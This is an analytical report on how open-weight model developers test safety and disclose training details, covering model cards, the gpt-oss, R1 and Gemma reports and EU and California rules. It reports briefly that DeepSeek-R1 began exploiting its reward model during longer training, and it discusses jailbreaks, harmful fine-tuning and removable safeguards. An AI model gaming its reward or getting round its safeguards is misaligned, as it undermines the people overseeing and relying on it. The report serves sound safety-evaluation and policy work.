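Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI. They argue that before releasing the weights of a frontier model, a developer should modify the model as an attacker might and measure the modified model's most dangerous capabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats harmful fine-tuning as a necessary part of any worst-case assessment.

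Tse and colleagues add that a developer should test again after a material change to the training data, post-training, architecture or tools. This would apply to many point releases, including GLM-5.2, which was far better at coding than GLM-5.1.

Few developers appear to test in a way that suits open weights. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), published in May by the research organisation RAND, reviewed the evaluation of 37 model families released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. It argues that existing practices mostly suit closed models and miss the particular risks of releasing weights. Only one of the 37 families met all four of the paper's criteria for "proportional evaluation", and most met none.

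RAND's summary doesn't name the successful family or define the criteria, which it labels PE1 to PE4, so the totals don't show which tests developers skip most often. The totals also count every family equally, although a weak model needs less testing than a strong one. If the reviewers relied on published documents, as such reviews usually do, they couldn't distinguish a developer that tested thoroughly but published nothing from one that didn't test, though readers can't rely on unpublished tests anyway.

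### Safety content in 500 model cards

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, looked at the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Their position paper, from the machine-learning conference ICML, found a card for nearly every model but much less about safe use:

| Item | Models | Share |
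|---|---|---|
| Model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| Acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

An acceptable use policy lists things users may not do with a model, such as breaking the law or deceiving people. The 21.2% excludes Alibaba's Qwen models, because Alibaba's policy is on its website but isn't mentioned in the cards or licences. Qwen models make up 19.2% of the sample, so including them would almost double the share. Chae and colleagues were probably right to leave them out, since someone who reads only the card wouldn't know the policy exists.

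Researchers searched the model cards for words in 12 categories of risk. Words related to information security appeared in 288 cards, those related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons in 256, and those related to harmful bias in 183. The number of matches depended mainly on the developer. Cards from Meta and Google had many, while Qwen cards had few. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation.

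These counts are weak evidence of safety reporting. The CBRN list includes any word that begins with "capabilit", so a card that advertises "strong coding capabilities" counts as mentioning weapons. The information security list also includes "capabilities", along with "availability", and this may help explain why those two categories ranked highest. An instruction to set up a Python environment counts under environmental impacts.

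The search can also miss real results. The sentence "The model refused 98% of jailbreak attempts in red-team tests" contains none of the listed words, though it reports a result from red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. A keyword count can show that a topic is probably absent if the list covers the topic well, and it can help find cards worth reading, but it can't show that a developer ran a test. The 75.2% for safety fields may have the same weakness if it comes from the same search.

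The paper's more useful criticism is that developers often warn in model cards that a model "may generate harmful content" without saying what they tested, how the model failed or what kind of prompt made it fail. They also rarely disclose which other models shaped their model's refusals through synthetic data, distillation or feedback, so a user who sees an odd refusal can't tell where it came from.

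Chae and colleagues propose to combine three documents:

- A **safety card** would record the model's ancestry, the source of feedback at each stage of post-training, and its observed behaviour under misuse.
- A **use policy** based on a standard template would set out what users may not do.
- A **licence** written for models would include the policy, so that it binds users legally.

The last change addresses a conflict in many current releases. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 leave little room for a separate list of banned uses. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 with its own usage policy, which may therefore be hard to enforce. A better licence would help against a company that cares about lawsuits but do little against an anonymous attacker.

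Even without the licence, the safety card would be useful for filling some of the gaps in the documentation of post-training. It has a line for each stage, from supervised fine-tuning to safety tuning, with a place to say whether people or models gave the feedback, but scores on safety benchmarks are optional. Chae and colleagues prioritise ancestry over scores, which makes sense for tracing a fault but is less helpful to someone deciding whether a model is safe enough to use.

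### What four developers reported

OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and Moonshot have each published safety results for an open-weight model, with very different aims. Google's results are for Gemma 3, the predecessor of its current Gemma 4.

| Release | Main risks tested | Tester | Version tested | Published detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI self-improvement | OpenAI, with outside reviewers of its methods | Released model, and versions fine-tuned to be more dangerous | Model card, separate paper, and lists of outside advice taken and rejected |
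| DeepSeek-R1 (September 2025 paper) | Harmful answers and jailbreaks | DeepSeek | Model alone, and with the filters of DeepSeek's own service | Safety report in the supplement to the *Nature* paper |
| Gemma 3 (March 2025) | Child safety, harmful content, unfair portrayal of groups, knowledge relevant to CBRN weapons | Google's internal teams | Model without safety filters | General conclusions with few figures |
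| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Hacking | Moonshot; later AISI | Versions with and without security training data; AISI tested the released one | Description of the tasks and two success rates |

OpenAI came closest to testing what an attacker might build. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then comparing the results with other open-weight and closed models. The modified versions did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" danger threshold in both areas. They were at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models.

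James Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model o3 on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well, and the best models were within five points of the estimated level of human experts.

A score below o3's is also limited evidence that an open-weight model is safe to release, because OpenAI can monitor o3's users and withdraw o3. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that open-weight models should have a lower threshold, under which a model could score below o3 and still be too dangerous to release.

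METR (2025), an outside evaluation group, reviewed OpenAI's fine-tuning method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine of them, and METR judged that it had at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent. One of those six was to run more checks on ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures. It was the only one of four biology tests on which the score hadn't passed the baseline, so much of the case for a lower danger rating depended on it.

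METR's review covered biological and chemical risks and hacking but not AI self-improvement, and METR didn't judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. The table of contents of OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists three self-improvement tests, including SWE-bench Verified. An appendix lists the outside recommendations that OpenAI adopted and those it rejected, so readers can judge whether OpenAI left out something important.

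DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate when the model ran alone and much better with the filters DeepSeek uses on its own service. The first rating applies to people who download the weights. DeepSeek also acknowledged that jailbreaks worked on R1, that better reasoning could make harmful answers more practical, and that further training could weaken its protections. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises DeepSeek and Alibaba for releasing later models without presenting tests comparable to those for gpt-oss.

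Google tested Gemma 3 without filters, which suits a model that people will run without them. It reported "major improvements" over earlier Gemma models and few violations of its content policies. However, it used only English prompts and gave almost no numbers in the model card, so readers can't tell how often violations occurred.

Moonshot's model card for Kimi K3 doesn't discuss risks. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company measured how much removing security-related training data reduced the model's hacking ability. OpenAI also tried filtering training data for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues report that this didn't work, although other researchers have successfully used filtering to limit a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. Casper and colleagues add that model cards often omit how much data the developer removed, which makes it hard to explain why the results differ.

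Z.ai let selected security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 first, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights last. This gave the company a chance to find problems while it could still fix them. Tse and colleagues describe the order of these steps but not the tests or their results.

### What a safety score needs beside it

STREAM, a 2025 checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge, lists what an outside expert needs to interpret a score. Among other things, it says the developer should explain the threat behind the test, give a sample question, describe how answers were marked, and say which safeguards were active. The developer should also report uncertainty, compare the model with human experts, and state what result would have changed its conclusion.

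Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports for three closed models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available in spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were met only partly. No report met the remaining seven, which included providing a sample question and a full account of how the testers prompted the model.

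Missing details can change the meaning of a score. In the o3 report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one answer from several. The test's makers recommend a harder format, in which the model has to pick every correct answer. When they used it, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a real improvement in a potentially dangerous skill that the easier format had not shown.

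Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts and found that Gemini beat them on three of six tests and was plausibly level on the other three. The original chart showed steady progress, while the version with experts raises the question of whether the model could replace scarce expertise. (For one test, the experts had taken a harder version, so that comparison flatters the model.)

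Anthropic described one of its private tests as 33 questions on biological weapons but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions required recalling facts or planning. With so few questions, a score of 50% would have a standard error of almost nine percentage points.

The checklist item about active safeguards is probably the most important one for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards. Suppose a model refuses half the questions on a test and answers 80% of the rest correctly. If the tester marks refusals as wrong, the model scores 40%. A copy without the refusals could score about 80% if the refused questions were no harder than the others. A developer that reports only the 40% leaves out how the model might perform once a user removes its refusals.

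STREAM version 1 doesn't cover hacking, human trials or red-teaming. The people who wrote the standard also made the comparison, though Reed and colleagues sent their judgements to the three companies for comment. Their sample is old, and it contains no open-weight models, so it can't show how open-weight developers would score.

### Costs and hazards of reporting more

Many small developers could not run the strictest tests. To test a modified model, they would need to train it again, find or write dangerous tasks, and pay people who understand the results. The *Science Policy Forum Paper* from Irregular, a security company, summarizes work on proportionate evaluation and lists computing power, development time and release delays among the burdens of testing. The safety card proposed by Chae and colleagues runs to several pages, and its instructions call for new safety tests after any significant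 modification. A student who fine-tunes a small model to sort recipes would gain little from completing the card.

Chae and colleagues reply that model cards serve technically capable readers, who can use more detail than ordinary consumers can. This addresses the worry that nobody would read the cards, but not the cost of running the tests. Tse and colleagues give a better answer by proposing to match the testing to the model's abilities. Models beyond the closed frontier would get the most scrutiny, and those well below it would need only a simplified evaluation. They don't quantify "well below", which matters for developers such as Z.ai, whose models are a few months behind the frontier.

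A developer can also argue that its model adds no danger beyond that of models others have already released. This is reasonable for one release, and it was part of OpenAI's case for gpt-oss. But the next developer can use gpt-oss as its comparison. Tse and colleagues warn that each release may add only a little danger while the total keeps growing.

An open letter hosted by Microsoft (2026) argues that open weights let many researchers find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. Outside testing has revealed a lot about these models and spreads the cost of testing. But it mostly begins after the weights are released, when the developer can use the findings only for its next model.

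Publishing more detail about safety tests can be dangerous. A realistic test question about a biological weapon might teach a reader something, and a precise account of how testers got around a model's refusals could serve as instructions. The proposed safety card has this problem because it includes a field for the most effective way to bypass the model's safeguards. The developer of a closed model could fix the weakness before describing it, but a description of an open-weight model's weakness would remain useful to attackers for as long as people kept copies of the model.

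Reed and colleagues suggest removing the sensitive parts of a sample question, such as the name of a pathogen, and giving the full details to an independent organisation that can publicly confirm that the testing was sound. OpenAI did something similar when it shared an early draft of its fine-tuning paper with METR and other reviewers. Publishing the number of questions, the uncertainty, the human baseline and the version tested would rarely help an attacker, so the risk of misuse is a weak reason to leave them out.

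## Why are details withheld, and what do legal duties change?

Developers rarely explain why they leave something out of a release document. When they do, they usually cite competition. In 2023, a member of Mistral's team wrote on Hugging Face that the company couldn't share details of Mistral 7B's training or datasets because the field was so competitive. That year, OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding details, including model size, from its report on GPT-4, a closed model. In December 2025, xAI sued California over a law on training data disclosure, arguing that complying would reveal its trade secrets.

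Critics and researchers have inferred most of the other reasons: fear of copyright lawsuits, the cost of experiments, the rush to release and the marketing value of good evaluation scores. Outsiders can check which omissions each reason would explain, but they can't confirm developers' motives.

### Stated and inferred reasons

Competition is a believable reason for hiding a recipe, because rivals copy what a developer publishes. Alibaba and Ai2 both used GRPO after DeepSeek described it. Slaughter and May's *Just in time* also links the growing reluctance to disclose data to competition between developers. But DeepSeek publishes its algorithms in detail while leaving out the number of prompts. It may consider its data harder for rivals to replace than its algorithms, or riskier to describe.

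Disclosing training data carries legal risk. In February 2023, Meta listed the data sources for its first LLaMA model, including Books3, a collection of pirated books. Authors cited that list when they sued Meta on 7 July. Eleven days later, Meta published the Llama 2 paper, which described its training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. The paper was presumably almost finished before the suit, so the suit probably didn't cause the vaguer description, though authors had already sued OpenAI. The financial stakes have grown since then. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one authors' lawsuit for $1.5 billion.

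Fear of lawsuits could explain why a release doesn't list the books and websites used in training, but it is a poor explanation for leaving out the number of preference pairs or the token limit on a test.

Cost could explain why developers publish so few ablations of full-scale pre-training, but it is a weaker explanation for smaller experiments. Repeating DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training without one component would take about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost about $13 million if each chip managed 400 trillion operations a second and cost $2 an hour. Developers can run ablations on smaller models instead, as DeepSeek did for V3, and most post-training experiments are much cheaper than pre-training. Developers presumably run many of these cheaper comparisons to make their own decisions, and publishing the results would cost little.

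The speed of releases explains why documents come out late better than it explains why they leave out facts. Google released the weights of Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026 and the technical report three months later, according to Kili Technology, a data-labelling company. Even then, Google gave no token count for any of the five model sizes.

Developers have a marketing incentive to omit details, although none has said that this is why it does so, and none is likely to. A table of high scores attracts customers on launch day, while error bars or an overlap figure can only make the scores look weaker. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest companies want to avoid a very low transparency ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one.

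The risk of misuse can justify withholding a working jailbreak, but not the number of mathematics problems used in reinforcement learning.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models", which include the main open-weight language models. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four documentation duties, only one of which requires a public document.

| Duty | Who receives the information | Free and open-source models |
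|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Exempt, unless the model poses systemic risk |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Those companies | Exempt, unless the model poses systemic risk |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | No duty to publish it | Not exempt |
| Summary of training content | The public | Not exempt |

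Readers would learn the most about post-training from the technical documentation. An annex to the Act requires it to cover the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is designed to optimise, and the number of data points. For models with systemic risk, it must also include evaluation methods and results. Regulators must keep confidential information private, and developers of exempt open-source models don't have to give them this documentation.

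A model described as "open source" in a launch post may not qualify for the exemption. The licence must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and the Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement above a certain scale. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 has such a condition, so the model probably doesn't qualify. DeepSeek-V4's MIT licence meets the licence requirements.

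DeepSeek-V4-Pro could still lose the exemption because of its training compute. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and V4-Pro's pre-training is estimated at 97% of that. Post-training and synthetic data generation also count towards the total, so V4-Pro would exceed the threshold if they added a little more than 3% to its pre-training compute.

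Companies that fine-tune someone else's model have much lighter duties. Under the guidelines, they normally count as the provider of a new model only if they use more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Few post-training projects use nearly that much, so most carry no duty to publish a summary.

The rules have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released on or after that date, while providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

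The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, after the provisional deal described in Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). The amendments kept the original dates for the training summary but delayed several other parts of the Act. For example, Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output as artificial.

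The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies, including developers that had published no training summary, how they comply with copyright rules. A company that ignores repeated requests can be fined for that alone.

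### What Google's summary adds for Gemma 4

Gemma 4's model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, can be compared directly with the summary that the EU requires, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026).

| Topic | Data section of the model card | EU summary |
|---|---|---|
| Main sources | Web documents, code, mathematics, images, audio | Similar categories, plus video |
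| Cut-off date | January 2025 | January 2025 |
| Post-training data | Nothing | Instruction-tuning, reinforcement learning and human-preference data, with no amounts |
| Synthetic data | Nothing | Generated with Gemini 3 models, and possibly with internal models |
| User data | Nothing | Data from Google's services, such as chats with the Gemini apps |
| Private data from third parties | Nothing | Subjects include education, scientific reasoning and mathematics |
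| Named datasets or websites | None | None |

The information about synthetic data is the most useful addition. Anyone trying to trace a behavior or mistake in Gemma 4 can now examine Gemini 3 as a likely source. The information also shows that the January 2025 cut-off date is incomplete, because Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025 and that model's output can't be from January or earlier. The EU's form asks for the latest date on which the developer acquired training data, but Google gave the model's "knowledge cut-off" instead.

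Google states that it uses user data "to train AI models", which could mean Gemma 4 or its models in general. The form also requires only a broad size range. The top range for text starts at 10 trillion tokens, so models trained on 11 trillion and 40 trillion tokens would fall in the same range.

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades these summaries for transparency and usefulness. The lab's *Gemma 4* (2026) gives Google's summary a C for both. The summary scores 7% for transparency about public datasets, because Google wrote a sentence about "various sectors" in the space for a list of large datasets.

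In *Methodology*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) combine answers to up to 242 questions into the grades, weighting each question by how important they judge it. They treat an answer as correct unless something else in the summary contradicts it, so a good grade doesn't mean that anyone has verified the contents. The summary for Gemma 4 got full marks for correctness in the section with the cut-off date, because spotting the problem with that date requires knowing when Gemini 3 came out.

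A developer can give far more detail on the same form. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Apertus 1.5, gives a total of 17 trillion tokens, names more than a dozen datasets with their licences, and links to the code that prepares the data. The institute ticked "yes" for synthetic data but did not name the models that produced it, and on that one point Google disclosed more.

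The form asks developers to list the top 10% of the domain names they crawled, ranked by how much data each supplied. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that lawyers were unsure from the start how to count these domains. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab found no provider that had named its crawled websites by August 2026, and no summary that mentioned the data sources at issue in current AI lawsuits. These omissions fit the explanation that developers fear copyright claims, but don't prove it.

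### California, China and developers abroad

California's training data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources, the approximate number of data points, whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law counts fine-tuning as training and has no exemption for open-source models. A new version, including a point release, needs its own disclosure if it performs substantially differently. But the law has no standard form and no penalty of its own, so a developer can satisfy much of it with general descriptions.

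Under Chinese rules from 2023, regulators can require a company that offers a generative AI service to explain the source, size and type of its training data, along with its labelling rules and algorithms. Readers would want to know the labelling rules for preference data, but the company explains them to the government, not to the public.

The European rules apply to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. In early August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab had found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. By early December, it had also found summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance, according to its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*. Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai are neither among the providers with summaries nor on the lab's preliminary list of missing summaries.

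The lab gave DeepSeek-V4's summary a D+ for both transparency and usefulness. DeepSeek had already published some of the same information in April, in a separate eight-page document. DeepSeek (2026) describes the use of licensed datasets, measures to remove personal information, and question-and-answer pairs for post-training, "with a small portion potentially based on user input". The much longer technical report covers none of these in its description of V4's data.

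But the new document is partly boilerplate. Its description of public data appears word for word in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which collects DeepSeek's statements about its models from the previous year. The report also includes a claim that V3's base model was trained only on "plain web pages and e-books". The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the e-books were the licensed data.

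Regulators have less power over open weights when a developer has little business in their market. In the related area of data protection, *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026) reports that DeepSeek cooperated more reluctantly in Europe than elsewhere and that Italy's ban was still in force a year later. It attributes the difference in cooperation partly to how much leverage each regulator had. Blocking an app also doesn't remove weights that people have already downloaded.

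### The peer review of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek submitted its R1 paper to *Nature*, which published it in September 2025. R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Eight specialists reviewed the paper, and *Nature* published their comments with DeepSeek's replies.

The reviewers asked for clearer technical details, including the kinds of data DeepSeek had used, and for less language that described the model as if it were a person. They also raised the lack of safety testing and the chance that the model had seen its test questions. DeepSeek's answers made the paper much more useful:

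| Topic | January 2025 preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning prompts | No counts | Counts by subject, such as about 26,000 in mathematics |
| Preference and safety data | No counts | 66,000 preference pairs and 106,000 answers labelled safe or unsafe |
| Settings | Very few | Learning rate, KL penalty, group size and number of steps |
| Cost | Not given | About $294,000, on top of the cost of the base model |
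| Overlap with tests | Not covered | A 10-gram check that removed about six million texts in mathematics alone |
| Safety | A brief mention | A full set of tests, with comparisons to other models |

DeepSeek also disclosed that it used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit the reward model when training went on for longer. Another team could easily lose weeks finding this out. DeepSeek told the reviewers that it had not copied reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its web data contained some of those models' answers.

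The published version still doesn't fully document how R1 was trained. DeepSeek released samples of the data but not the complete datasets. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, which presents a published critique of the study, argues that the training data remains opaque and the work hard to reproduce. Peer review also took most of the year, and by the time the paper came out, DeepSeek had released an updated R1 and a newer model, V3.1.

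Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer from Hugging Face, called the review "a very welcome precedent". DeepSeek hasn't followed that precedent closely. For V4, it gave no prompt counts and referred readers to earlier papers for most of the reinforcement learning settings.

### Which pressures have produced more disclosure

European law has probably produced the most new documents. The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries on the EU's form by 7 August 2025 and 80 by early December. Some of the increase may come from further searching, and 11 of the 80 cover Microsoft's Phi models, several of which are years old. In March 2026, leading developers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI still hadn't published a summary on the form, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate*.

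The timing suggests that developers responded more to the threat of fines than to the duty itself. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* had earlier guessed that companies were delaying until enforcement began and waiting for someone else to go first. Google's summary for Gemma 4 fits that guess, as it is dated 31 July 2026, almost four months after the model's release and two days before the Commission could impose fines.

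Even with enforcement, the lab still lists 46 models for which it could find no summary. They include OpenAI's gpt-oss, which came out three days after the duty took effect, and recent Granite models from IBM, which has the highest score in the transparency index. IBM's case shows that a company can answer researchers' questions thoroughly and still leave an official form unpublished, or at least hard to find.

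Peer review produced far more detail about post-training than the law did, but only for one model. The EU summary for Gemma 4 lists three kinds of post-training data in a single sentence, while the published R1 paper gives amounts and settings and reports a failure. The EU's form requires no information about evaluation, so the public still depends on what the developer chooses to put in its score table.

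Repositories could require more documentation. Hugging Face, for example, could refuse to list a model without a completed card, but it doesn't, and about a third of the models there have no card. It has made outside results easier to add. In *Add ExtractBench evaluation results*, boyang-runllama asked to add a score from a separate benchmark to Gemma 4's page. Such additions help readers find third-party scores, but they don't supply the missing settings for Google's own scores.

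The evidence for customer pressure is weaker. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to businesses disclose more than those selling to consumers, which could mean that business customers ask harder questions. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) attributes the differences mainly to each company's priorities. Large customers can also get answers under confidentiality agreements, which keep those answers from the public.

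The AI Office intends to revise its form over time, and could make it much more useful for documenting post-training by adding a few fields for the number and source of fine-tuning examples, preference pairs and reinforcement learning prompts. Alibaba has published the number of problems in one stage of Qwen3's training, and DeepSeek published several such counts for R1, so other developers would struggle to argue that these totals are too sensitive to share.
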